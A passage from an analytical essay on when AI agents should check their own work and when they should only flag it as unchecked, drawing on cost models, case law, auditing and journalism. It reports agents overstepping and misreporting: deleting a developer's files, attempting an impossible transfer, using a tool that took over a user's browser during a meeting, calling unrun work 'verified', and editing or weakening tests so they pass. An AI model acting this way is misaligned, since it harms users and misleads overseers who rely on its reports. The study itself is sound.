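The inputs are only illustrative, and q in particular is a guess, because the experiments on warnings did not measure how often people act on flags in work reports. But the first two results hold for any q, because the limit is a weighted average of the user's cost, $10, and the expected loss that a check prevents, pLd, which is $90. Since the limit is always between $10 and $90, the agent should run the $0.50 tests even if the user acts on every flag, and should not spend $300 on the training run even if the user ignores them all. With $50,000 at stake, a flag would be better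 than the training run only if the user acted on at least about 97% of flags.

When the user heeds every flag (q = 1), the rule becomes a < u, and all that matters is who can check more easily. That is usually the agent for a test suite, but it may be the user for a website's layout on a phone, because the user has a phone to hand.

The user may not have a $10 check either. If the user would also have to pay $300 for the training run, the limit is $174, and the agent should still flag. Nobody should do that run when only $500 is at stake, because it costs $300 and prevents an average loss of $90. A bare "I have not checked this" might prompt the user to do the run anyway, so the agent should also say what the check would cost.

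The way an agent writes a flag can also change q. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake stood out more. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic talk about benchmark scores can have the opposite effect, leading users to check less or stop altogether. A flag from an agent with a reputation for reliability may therefore do less good than the same flag from a mediocre one.

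The rule adds up costs regardless of who pays them. If the user pays for each action the agent takes, the user bears both the cost of the tests and the loss from a fault. Under a flat monthly fee, the developer pays for the tests and the user bears the loss. The developer saves money whenever the agent flags something instead of testing it, even when testing would have cost less overall.

### What the calculation leaves out

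Even when the rule favours a $300 training run, the agent should ask before spending the user's money, and say what the run would cost and what it could reveal. Asking also helps because the agent can often estimate the cost of a check, but the user usually knows better how much harm a fault would do.

An agent without the password to a test database cannot run the tests, so a flag is the best it can do until the user supplies the password. Delay also counts against checking. If a sale opens in an hour and the tests take three hours, waiting for them could do more harm than a fault in the work would. The agent can sometimes deliver the work with a flag, let the tests run and send the result later.

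Some checks cause harm. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos 5 built a tool to take screenshots of a website it was improving. The tool captured the user's screen and controlled the user's browser. Mythos then noticed that the user was in a video meeting in that browser, but used the tool anyway. Its notes from earlier work already described a safer method, which later worked on the first try. The check was worth making, but the easiest way to make it interfered with the user's meeting.

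Even looking at something can have unwanted consequences, as when someone opens a link that works only once. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built an artificial version of this problem. Agents could read records and then travel back in time once to change events, but they could no longer change anything they had read about. Four models read the record that locked in the event they needed to change in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. For three of the four, a reminder on every record prevented most of these mistakes. Time travel is very different from ordinary office work, but the result suggests that agents tend to act as if looking has no consequences.

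A fault that is found also has to be repaired, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that cost in a similar calculation. If a repair costs r regardless of who finds the fault, the rule uses L − r in place of L. A $100 repair would lower the limit in the first example from $58 to about $47. Repairs often cost more when the user finds the fault, because the user has to explain the problem and wait for another attempt, and this extra cost pushes the limit back up.

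### When the agent's tests share its mistakes

So far, the agent's check has been as good as the user's. But an agent that misreads a request can write tests based on the same misreading, and they will pass. If the agent's check catches a share d₁ of faults and the user's catches d₂, the rule becomes:

check if a < qu + pL(d₁ − qd₂)

Suppose the agent's tests would catch only 30% of the faults that matter, while the user's check would still catch 90%. The limit falls to −$2, so even a free check is worse than a flag. This result depends on the assumption that a user who reads "The tests pass" won't look any further, whereas a flag would lead 40% of users to do their own, much better check. But the agent can both check and flag by running its tests and reporting, "My tests pass, but I wrote them from my own reading of your request."

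Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured how much an agent's tests miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote tests for them, five times for each service. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the services with deliberate faults, 46 in all. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Another copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. Tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%, so the other company's model did no better than the builder here, although a single pair of models is too few to say much about that.

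Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the study found no case of code and tests sharing a misreading. It found instead that the builder had handled some subtle situations correctly but never tested them, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke that handling. The second copy's advantage also came from only two of the three services.

At the prices in the first example, catching another 10% of faults is worth about $10 when a fault costs $500, and about $1,000 when it costs $50,000. The second copy used roughly 126,000 tokens, the pieces of text that developers usually charge for. It also raised false alarms. If the researchers had required all its tests to pass, they would have rejected correct programs in 8 of 15 cases, even after fixing a defect in their own software that had made many valid tests fail. The rule doesn't count false alarms, though somebody has to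 spend time on each one.

### The script that counted missing ages as zero

In the examples above, the agent does not know whether its work is wrong, but in Anthropic's test with missing ages, both models knew there was an error. The script counted two of the 42 users as zero years old, which lowered the average age from 37 to 35.24. The user had asked the models only to add the median. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the average anyway, admitted that this went slightly beyond the request and explained how to undo it. Claude Mythos 5 left the zeros in and offered to change them.

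There is a good case for correcting the script. An age of zero is plainly wrong for a user whose age is missing, and the correction takes one line, which the user can easily reverse. If the agent only offers to make the correction, the wrong figures stay in place unless the user reads the note and replies. Opus 4.8 also had a practical reason to correct the average, because calculating only the median properly would have left two figures in the same file that treated missing ages differently.

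The argument for leaving the script alone is that the user has the right to decide. The user did not ask for a new average, and other people may already be using the old one. If a colleague compares the figure each month, a jump from 35.24 to 37 will look as if the users have become older. Reporting the correction prevents this only if the right person reads the report, and the offer has the same weakness.

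Opus 4.8 made the better choice for a script that nobody else depends on. If a published report used the average, Mythos 5's restraint would be better, provided it called the zeros a mistake. The agent can often tell which case applies by searching the project for other uses of the average, which takes almost no effort. If the search doesn't settle it, the agent can add a correct average beside the old one and label both.

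### Actions that nobody can undo

The user can reverse either version of the age script, but not a payment, a deletion or a message to every customer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can hedge, but an agent cannot undo an action by expressing doubt afterwards.

When the user reads the flag only after such an action, the user's check can reveal the fault but can't prevent the loss, so q hardly matters. Ignoring any time the user wastes on a late check, the agent should check whenever a is less than pLd. In the earlier examples, this raises the limit on a from $58 to $90 and from $5,404 to $9,000.

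Agents sometimes warn people too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one set of tests, the model Qwen3.5-27B could make an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of the runs in which it did so, its final message mentioned the other matching record, so the user would have learned about the ambiguity after the agent had cancelled one of the two.

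A developer reported a more damaging case in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, the developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

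The message was candid, but it could not bring back the files. The agent needed to find out where the folders led before it deleted anything. The instruction to test before touching the originals did not protect them, because the agent was preparing a test at the time. The developer had already given it ten similar tasks, and all had gone well, so an agent could reasonably have thought a fault quite unlikely. With that much to lose, a quick look at the folders would still have been worthwhile.

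A warning before an irreversible action is useful if the agent then waits for an answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked for a $5 million transfer from a personal account containing $4,825.33. Three models read the balance and attempted the transfer anyway, and only the lack of funds stopped them. Answering a question first would have taken the user a few seconds.

Developers can enforce the pause in the software around the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. The researchers blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence from the files or the user confirmed the command. This cut the rate of harmful "corrections" from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule telling agents to find evidence first did nearly as well, at 13.2%. Even with the block, agents still often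 confessed to mistakes they had not made.

An agent can also decline to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, describe an agent with a sixty-day-old delivery address in its notes. It can send routine printed documents there without checking. Before it sends something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should not send the item. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, but a mistake does more harm when the item is valuable.

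Sometimes the agent should hold work back even if it passes a check. In the earlier example, the work starts with a 20% chance of being wrong and the check catches 90% of faults. If the check never rejects good work, then work that passes still has about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. With $50,000 at stake, that is an expected loss of about $1,220. If holding back costs less than this, the agent should hold back whether the work passes or fails, so the check isn't worth paying for.

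Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle and compared it with a fixed policy that had the same information. Their system spent about a third less on checking. Neither the system nor the fixed policy let a harmful action through in the main test, but the system allowed the agent to go ahead in only 44% of cases. Users would have to decide whether they wanted an agent that cautious.

### Flags that disappear between agents

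When work passes through several agents, the user can heed a flag only if every agent keeps it. If each handover preserves a flag 70% of the time, the flag survives three handovers about 34% of the time. A user who would heed 40% of the flags they receive then heeds about 14% of the original ones. In the first example, this raises the limit on the cost of the agent's own check from $58 to $79.

Handovers happen even when there seems to be only one agent. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it writes a summary, drops most of the earlier record and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) notes that the next instance of the model reads this summary as its own notes, often without any person seeing it. If the summary leaves out "not tested", the omission may go unnoticed.

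Qualifications are easy to lose because a summary is meant to be short. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) had models compress handovers to 25 words and scored how well the contents survived. When the next agent's job was to write a report, facts about the task scored 0.99 with both main models, but the limits on those facts scored 0.75 with one and 0.55 with the other. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summarisers dropped an "unverified" label in 10–13% of outputs, and that small models compressing notes for storage dropped it in 36–90%.

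Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the usual form of a handover makes this worse. One agent passes another a command, a search query or a filled-in field, and a choice the first agent was sure of looks the same as one it nearly made differently. The second agent can look for signs of trouble, but it can't tell how unsure the first agent was. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state along with the decision, though people could not read such a signal as they read a flag. The paper is mainly a position paper with small supporting experiments.

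A simpler measure is to put the flag in a labelled field. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims two ways, with the flag either in brackets after the claim or in a separate field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then compressed the notes heavily, in some trials from eight notes to 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the flag 30% of the time with the field and 14% with the brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time. Making the bracketed flag longer didn't help.

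Labelled fields are easy to add and worth using, but under this much pressure the caveat still disappeared about half the time or more. If a check takes little effort, the agent should make it before the first handover. Later agents may build on faulty work, which makes the fault harder to fix, and checking first removes the need for a flag that could get lost. When the first agent cannot check, the software can store the claim's verification status outside the text that agents rewrite, and block the work's release until somebody clears the claim.

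### Cheaper checks leave less of an excuse

Checks by AI models are quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model review that costs $300 today would cost about $23 a year from now. The limit in the first example is $58, so an agent that is right to only flag the work today should have it reviewed by then.

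The change could be slower. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and they find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. After two years, it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, the $300 review would cost $64 next year, just above the limit. Their figures also don't cover checks whose cost depends on something other than the price of using a model. The $300 training run, for example, needs hours on a computer, and the price of computing has fallen much more slowly.

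The price of an agent's checks is falling faster than the cost of a user's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is likewise falling faster than the cost of having people verify it, which creates pressure to use unverified work. As agents produce more, each user also has more flags to deal with in the same number of hours, so q is likely to fall. Both trends favour having the agent check. Cost is already a poor reason to skip a $0.50 test run, and each year it will justify skipping fewer of the larger checks. A flag will still be the right response when the agent lacks a password or needs the user's permission, because lower prices don't remove those obstacles.

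## How law, accounting and journalism treat disclaimed checks

People handed over unchecked work with a warning long before AI agents did. English judges accepted such a warning from a bank in a case reported in 1964, and rejected one from a surveyor in 1989. Both cases are about who pays for a mistake, which is a narrower question than whether somebody should have checked, but the judges' reasons bear on both questions.

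### A bank's free letter

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, stood to lose its own money if its client Easipower did not pay. It asked its bank to find out about Easipower from Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners. *Hedley Byrne Heller*, a case summary from Sapienza University of Rome, quotes Heller's reply, a free letter headed "without responsibility on the part of this bank" that described Easipower as "considered good for its ordinary business engagements". Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000.

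The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, established in this case that a careless statement can make the speaker liable for financial loss even without a contract. The agency still lost, because Heller had refused responsibility at the top of the letter. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes one of the judges, who described that responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". The Lords did not decide whether Heller had been careless, as the trial judge had found, because the disclaimer defeated the claim either way.

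Lord Reid, another of the judges, described three choices for someone whose advice another person will trust. They can decline to answer. They can answer but make clear that they accept no responsibility, or that they have not made the inquiries a careful answer would need. Or they can simply answer, in which case they owe the listener reasonable care. An agent that reports "I think this fixes the crash, but I have not run the tests" has in effect made the second choice, which is legitimate on Lord Reid's account.

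It helped Heller that both sides were businesses and that the letter was free. According to *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the agency's side had also asked for the reference "without responsibility", the same terms on which Heller gave it. Heller still had to be honest, and the disclaimer would not have protected it if it had known that Easipower was about to collapse.

The heading also differed from a flag that a claim is unchecked. The agency could tell from it who would bear the loss if the reference was wrong, but not whether Heller had looked at Easipower's account that week or answered from memory.

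### A surveyor and a chimney

Jean Smith wanted to buy a house in Norwich. isurv's *Smith v Eric S Bush*, a summary for surveyors, describes it as modest and gives the price as £18,000, about a fifth of which she needed to borrow. Her lender had a firm of surveyors, Eric S Bush, inspect the house. Smith paid for the inspection and received a copy of the report, which disclaimed responsibility. Somebody had removed the chimney breasts, the brickwork that held up the chimneys, and the surveyor failed to notice that nothing had replaced them. Smith bought the house without getting her own survey, and part of a chimney later fell through the bedroom ceiling.

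Between the two cases, Parliament passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which let a business rely on a notice excluding liability for this kind of negligent loss only if the notice was reasonable. The surveyors argued that their disclaimer, like the one in *Hedley Byrne*, had stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability to exclude and the Act did not apply. The House of Lords rejected this argument in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). It held that the surveyors owed Smith a duty of care, that the Act covers notices that prevent a duty as well as notices that limit liability, and that this notice was unreasonable.

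Lord Griffiths listed four matters that a court should always consider:

- **Bargaining power.** Smith had no real chance to negotiate the disclaimer away.
- **Other advice.** She could have hired her own surveyor, but she would have paid twice for much the same inspection, which is a lot to ask of someone buying a cheap house.
- **Difficulty of the task.** Checking that a chimney has something under it is ordinary work for a surveyor. A disclaimer is easier to justify when the work is very difficult or risky.
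- **Who can bear the loss.** Surveyors can insure themselves and spread the cost over all their customers, while a single buyer may be ruined.

The bank's disclaimer might survive the same test under these factors. The agency was a business that could have asked for security or payment in advance, and predicting whether a company will pay its debts is harder than inspecting a chimney.

The decision may not apply to every buyer or property. Estates Gazette reported that the Court of Appeal, which heard the case earlier, thought the result might be different for "a surveyor or a lawyer who understands these matters". Lord Griffiths left open whether the same result would follow for commercial property and very expensive houses. For consumers, a fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since replaced the reasonableness test.

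A programmer who can test an agent's unchecked code is more like the advertising agency, while a shop owner who can't is more like Smith. The third factor counts against the agent in both cases, because running an existing test suite is one of the most ordinary tasks it does.

However, the surveyor's disclaimer was boilerplate that would have come with the report no matter how long he spent in the house. The judges did not have to decide what would have happened if he had written, "I did not check what is holding up the chimneys." Smith could then have asked a builder to look at the chimneys, for much less than the cost of a second survey. So the case is strong authority against blanket disclaimers, but much weaker authority on specific flags like this one.

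In a later UK Supreme Court case, *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), a bank had carelessly given a good reference for a gambler to a company that asked on a casino's behalf without mentioning the casino. The court held that the bank owed the casino no duty of care because it did not know the casino would rely on the reference. Eric S Bush, by contrast, knew that a buyer would probably rely on the report even though the lender had ordered it. An agent that writes handoff notes is closer to Eric S Bush's position than to the bank's, because it knows that somebody will pick up the work, though it may not know which agent or person.

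### Three grades of work on the same accounts

Judges look at a disclaimer after something has gone wrong, whereas accountants agree with the client in advance how much checking they will do. The standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which many countries use, provide for three grades of work on a company's annual accounts. An error in the accounts is "material" if it is big enough to affect readers' decisions.

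| Grade | Assurance | What the accountant does | What the accountant reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | None | Turns management's figures into accounts and reads the result for obvious errors | That the accountant did not have to verify the figures, and gives no opinion or conclusion on them |
| Review | Limited | Mainly questions management and looks for figures that do not fit together, and does more work if the accounts may be materially wrong | Whether anything has come to light that suggests a material error |
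| Audit | Reasonable, meaning high but not absolute | Works out where material errors are likely and tests the figures against evidence, such as invoices and letters from banks | An opinion on whether the accounts are fairly presented |

A compilation is the closest accounting equivalent to a report that says "I have not checked". ICPAU's *ISRS 4410*, a guide from Uganda's institute of accountants, explains that the accountant "is not required to verify the completeness or accuracy" of what management provides. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4410 (Revised), Compilation Engagements*, the accountant must still understand the business well enough to compile its accounts, and must read the finished accounts. If the records look incomplete or wrong, the accountant must ask management for better ones. If the accounts are misleading and management refuses to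 change them, the accountant must withdraw.

So the label covers only what the accountant did not look into, and does not excuse silence about a problem the accountant saw. Likewise, an agent that skips the tests but notices while editing that its fix will break the login page should report the problem, even if it truthfully says "I have not run the tests."

The label also limits what the accounts can be used for. Ciferi's *What clients ask for versus what you're allowed to sign*, a guide for practitioners, warns that a bank considering a loan will not accept a compilation because it provides no assurance. ICPAU is less strict and mentions bank lenders among the outsiders who may use compiled accounts. A lender could reasonably accept them as an orderly presentation of figures that it plans to check itself. In either case, the lender knows what level of assurance it is getting and can insist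 on a higher one before lending.

Accountants cannot agree to an audit, skip part of it and call the result a review. International auditing standards require a good reason for switching partway through to a check that gives less assurance. If the auditor cannot find evidence for what customers owe the company, the company's wish to avoid a bad opinion does not justify switching to a review. The auditor must first try other ways to get the evidence. The auditor may issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which tells readers that the auditor could not reach a view, only if those fail and the gap could affect the accounts seriously and widely. An auditor who could have checked but chose not to cannot use the disclaimer.

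Slight amendments to the standards, covering how accountants use the work of outside experts, take effect from 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). They affect audits and reviews, among other engagements, but not compilations.

This arrangement gives the best support to the view that disclosure can be enough, but only when the client has ordered work that doesn't include the check. An accountant who delivers a compilation to a client who ordered one has left nothing undone, but a client who ordered an audit has a complaint if the accountant delivers a compilation, however clearly it is labeled.

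### "Could not independently verify"

News agencies cannot agree with each reader on how thoroughly to check a claim. They often publish claims from war zones and closed countries with a note that the agency could not independently verify them. Readers would miss a lot of news if agencies reported only what their own staff had witnessed.

Reuters expects its journalists to try to check a claim, even if they disclose that it is unconfirmed. Its *Standards & Values* tells them to "be explicit about what you don't know", and also that when a rumour moves a market they have a duty to track it down and "verify it or knock it down". The 2008 edition of its handbook says that Reuters remains responsible for accuracy and for any libel when it repeats another organisation's story. Its journalists should make every effort to check the story and, if they cannot confirm it, make clear that they tried.

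The handbook does allow publication before checking in one situation, when another outlet's story is moving a market and Reuters must tell its financial clients at once why. The journalist must have seen the original story, not just a trader's account of it. The item must state that Reuters has not confirmed the story and is checking it, and it goes only to clients who use Reuters screens. This disclaimer covers the period while other staff try to confirm or refute the story, after which Reuters publishes an update.

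The same handbook warns reporters against writing "it was not known". When a reporter writes that it was not known who committed a robbery, somebody presumably does know, and the reporter usually means "I don't know". Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it called a question it had never tested "indeterminate".

English libel law also took account of efforts to check. The 2008 handbook lists ten factors that courts considered when a newspaper defended a story as in the public interest, including the steps taken to verify the information and the urgency of the matter. Courts had criticised papers for rushing out stories that could have waited for proper checks. In 2013 Parliament replaced this defence with one that depends on whether the publisher reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

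Newsroom practice can be much looser than Reuters' rules. Silverman (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, tracked more than 100 rumours through online news in late 2014. Most outlets repeated claims without adding any reporting. After one website reported that 11 airliners were missing from a Libyan airport, Silverman logged 19 follow-up stories, and only two added any reporting.

Outlets often hedged weakly, or hedged in the text but not in the headline. In 213 of 1,660 articles, the headline and the text disagreed about how certain the claim was, typically because the headline stated it as fact while the text only relayed it. Of 655 headlines that contained some hedge or attribution, 29.2% used "report" or a variant of it, while "rumor" and "allege" each appeared in fewer than 5%. "Report" is a poor warning because it may mean only that another website has published the same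 claim.

Even a well-placed label did not stop a claim from spreading. When a woman claimed to have had a third breast implanted, BuzzFeed called the story unverified in both headline and text, and people shared that version more than 30,000 times. Two later versions that called it a hoax got about 5,000 shares together. *New York* magazine stated the claim as fact in its headline and hedged only in the text. That article got more than 9,000 shares, and the corrected version got 25.

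Silverman also looked at whether outlets followed up on a claim after it was confirmed or disproved. All ten outlets he tracked on the news that Hewlett-Packard would split in two followed up, but only two of the ten that covered a false report of Islamic State fighters crossing from Mexico did. A reader who takes "unverified" to mean that the outlet is still checking will often be wrong.

These figures cover articles and shares, and Silverman did not test what readers believed. Some people may have shared the stories to make fun of them. He also chose his articles by searching for rumours, so the rates don't apply to news in general. He thinks hedging words may have little effect on readers, but he found no research that compared different hedging words.

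His remedy is a standard sentence stating that the outlet has not independently verified the claim, followed by its reason for publishing anyway. If an editor can't give a reason, the story should not run. The disclaimer could quickly become boilerplate, but the reason is harder to write without thinking. An agent could likewise give its reason for skipping the tests, and if it has none, it should probably run them.

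### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Other American judges then began issuing orders about AI in court filings, and two of those orders took nearly opposite approaches.

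Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal court in northern Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human being would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Judge Stephen Vaden, of the US Court of International Trade, required lawyers to disclose which program they had used and which passages it had drafted, and to certify that using it had not exposed confidential information. He did not require them to certify that their citations were real.

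Vaden's main worry was confidentiality, so it would be unfair to call his order a failed attempt at Starr's. But disclosure alone may not keep invented cases out of court. A lawyer could label every AI-written paragraph as Vaden asked and still cite a case that does not exist. The judge and the other side could use the labels to decide what to check, but they would have to do the checking themselves, whereas Starr's order requires the lawyer's side to check first.

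A general rule already required lawyers in Vaden's court to make the check. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi relied on existing duties of this kind when it dropped a plan for its own AI certificate. It warned lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence. In 2025, England's High Court similarly told lawyers that they have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources.

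As of 2026, American federal courts have no common rule on disclosing the use of AI, so a lawyer has to look up what each court or judge wants. The duty to check citations is much more uniform. A judge is very unlikely to accept a brief with the note "I have not checked whether these cases exist." Looking up a case takes a few minutes, the lawyer has been hired to know the law, and the judge's decision will bind people who never saw the note.

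### Where AI agents differ

In the cases where a disclaimer was enough, the person relying on it had usually accepted the lesser service beforehand or had a realistic way to get a better one. The advertising agency's side asked for a reference without responsibility, and an accountant's client chooses a compilation. An agent normally discloses that it has not checked after the work is done. That makes little difference to a user who only wanted a quick guess, but a user who wanted tested code is like a client who ordered an audit and learns at the end that the accountant did only a compilation.

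Journalism and auditing also call for some effort before a disclaimer. Reuters wants its journalists to try to confirm something before they write that they could not, and an auditor has to look for other evidence before disclaiming an opinion. Many of an agent's checks cost cents, much less than a professional's time, so cost is a weaker reason for an agent not to check.

The comparison with agents is weakest on consequences. Lord Griffiths could ask whether the surveyor or the buyer was better able to bear the loss, because the surveyor could buy insurance and pay damages. An agent can do neither, so the loss falls on the user, the company that supplied the agent or a third party, and the wording of the agent's flag may have little effect on which of them bears it. Accountants who misuse a label can lose their licence, which helps keep the meaning of "review" fixed. Nobody enforces a meaning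 for "verified" in an agent's report, and agents have used the word for anything from a full test run to a glance at a file's structure.

One difference in the agent's favour is that a user who reads "I have not run the tests" before relying on the code can tell the agent to run them, and may have the result within minutes. Smith could not send the surveyor back to look at the chimneys once she had bought the house, and a newspaper's readers cannot order it to make another phone call.

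## Whether rules for agents should require checking or only disclosure

Accountants, judges and editors settled their rules about unchecked work over decades, but the developers who train AI agents and the users who instruct them are still choosing theirs. They could require an agent only to report truthfully what it did and did not check, or they could require it to verify its work before every report. They could also adopt a conditional rule, under which the agent verifies a claim when the claim matters and checking it takes little effort, otherwise flags the specific gap, and stops before any irreversible step.

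Suppose an online shop gives its agent three jobs. The first is to fix a crash in the shop's search, and the test suite runs in under a minute. The second is to change how the shop takes card payments, but the payment tests need a password the agent does not have. The third is to delete the accounts of customers who have ordered nothing for five years. Nobody can restore a deleted account, but the agent could first check its list against the shop's order records.

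| Rule | Search fix | Payment change | Account deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | May skip the tests if it says so | Reports that it could not run the tests, and why | May delete the accounts and then admit that it never compared the lists |
| Always verify before reporting | Runs the tests | Cannot report at all | Compares the lists, but possibly only after the deletion |
| Conditional | Runs the tests | Flags the payment code as untested and says what is missing | Compares the lists first, and asks if any doubt remains |

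### Disclosure only

An agent can always obey a disclosure rule, because telling the truth about its own work requires no password and almost no time. Anyone with the log can see whether it obeyed. The rule also leaves the decision with the user, who usually knows better than the agent how much harm a fault would do. The rule gives the right result for the payment change, because the agent can only say which password is missing and which tests it could not run.

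A rule that requires checking also depends on honest reports, because an agent can otherwise appear to comply by writing "verified", as Claude Mythos 5 did for a workflow it had never run.

In the search fix example, an agent that never runs a test and always says so complies fully with a disclosure-only rule, but its users get only untested work. Their only protection is to read the flags, which they will soon stop doing if every report has one. The accounts example is worse, because the agent can comply by truthfully writing "I did not compare the list with recent orders" after it has deleted the accounts.

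An older proposal shows why a standard for statements cannot fix this. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. If an agent ran no tests, "All tests pass" would be a negligent falsehood, even without proof that the agent meant to deceive. "I have not run the tests" would not be one, because it is true, however negligent the agent was in not running them.

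### Always verify

Willison makes the best case for compulsory checking. He says programmers must see a change work themselves and then add an automated test for it, and he wants coding agents to do the same. Now that AI tools make automated tests easy to write, he sees no excuse for leaving them out.

Under the rule, the agent also doesn't have to decide how much checking is enough, which agents often judge badly. "Done" would always mean the same thing, which would help whoever picks up the work next.

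Some programmers already instruct their agents to check their work. *Verification before completion*, a set of instructions for coding agents, requires the agent to work out which command would prove a claim, run it in full and read the output before making the claim. An earlier test run does not count as evidence that the tests pass. Before saying that a bug is fixed, the agent must retry what originally went wrong. The instructions call skipping any step "lying, not verifying". That is unfair to an agent that skips the tests and admits it, though it may be useful to tell an agent that is about to write "All tests pass".

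The rule fails in the case of the payment change because the agent cannot verify the change. If it takes the rule literally, it can never report. It might keep trying, or it might check something easier and call that verification.

Anyone who enforces the rule in software therefore has to let the agent finish in some cases without passing the check. Programmers who use Claude Code can install a "Stop hook", a script that runs a check whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks the agent eight times in a row. Without a limit, an agent facing an impossible check would keep spending the user's money. But the user then receives work that has just failed its check eight times, so a rule that requires checking must also require the agent to disclose when the check has failed.

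An agent under pressure to show a passing test may also write one that doesn't test its change. For the search fix, it could test that a search for "shoes" finds shoes, which was already true before the fix. Willison has a good remedy, which is to require that the new test fail if somebody undoes the change. This will not catch a test that is too easy. Suppose the agent tests an empty query but not a query made of spaces. Its test fails without the fix and passes with it, but a customer who types three spaces still crashes the search. A more sophisticated testing method may not help either, because the agent can apply it to the parts of the program least likely to be wrong.

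An agent can also make a test pass by editing the test. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a guide for organisations, recommends blocking changes to test files while the agent is fixing a bug. This works when someone else has already written the tests, but not when the agent writes them from its own misreading of the request, as Codex CLI did in Dhuri's experiment.

Some compulsory checks are a waste of time. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment, which does not affect what the program does, a three-hour test run is very unlikely to find a problem with the change.

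A rule that only requires the agent to verify before reporting would not prevent the mistaken deletion. The agent could delete the accounts, then compare its list with the order records, and accurately report that it removed 40 active customers. To protect those customers, the rule has to require the check before the agent acts.

### The conditional rule

The conditional rule gives sensible results in all three jobs. It also fits the comparison of burdens, which favors checking whenever that is less of a burden than flagging the work as unchecked and leaving the check to others. People expect roughly the same of a competent employee, who tests a repair without being told to, says when something was impossible to test, and asks before destroying records.

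Its weakness is that the agent judges the cost and the stakes for itself. In the earlier example, a fault would cost $500 and the agent should spend up to $58 on a check. An agent that wrongly estimated the loss at $50 would set its limit at $9.40 and skip a worthwhile $20 check. It would not knowingly break any rule, and its report could be honest.

Training may bias that judgement as well. If an agent has been rewarded for finishing quickly, the agent may tend to conclude that checks take a lot of effort and that faults are unlikely. To an observer, this looks much like an honest misjudgement. The agent that watched a new release for one type of error while 77,000 other errors occurred may have thought it was watching closely enough.

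Stopping before an irreversible step still takes judgement, because the agent has to recognise the step as irreversible. Claude Code deleted a developer's working files while clearing out what it took to be a test copy, so an instruction to stop before deleting originals would not have helped.

### What developers now ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. Its standards of good professional work include doing careful work even if nobody will check it and, separately, being honest about what one did and didn't do. By those standards, an agent that skips an easy test and says so has been honest but not careful.

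In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic takes carelessness even more seriously. It wants the model both to check its assumptions diligently and to tell the user about failures and possible mistakes. The company writes, "We thus treat failures of diligence as potential alignment failures." In an alignment failure, a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, which is a different problem from lacking skill.

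Nobody can draw a sharp line between a model that misses a mistake and one that ignores it. If a weak model analyses corrupted data without comment, it probably didn't notice the corruption. A stronger model probably would have, so its silence is less likely to be an innocent mistake. Similarly, a capable agent that skips a test probably knew the test was there, but it may have skipped it because its instructions were unclear or because somebody had told it to save money.

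OpenAI's position is less clear. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model that lacks confidence in an answer should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. Read alone, that sentence allows a model to hedge instead of checking.

Other parts of the document favour checking. OpenAI ranks possible answers from best to worst:

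confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

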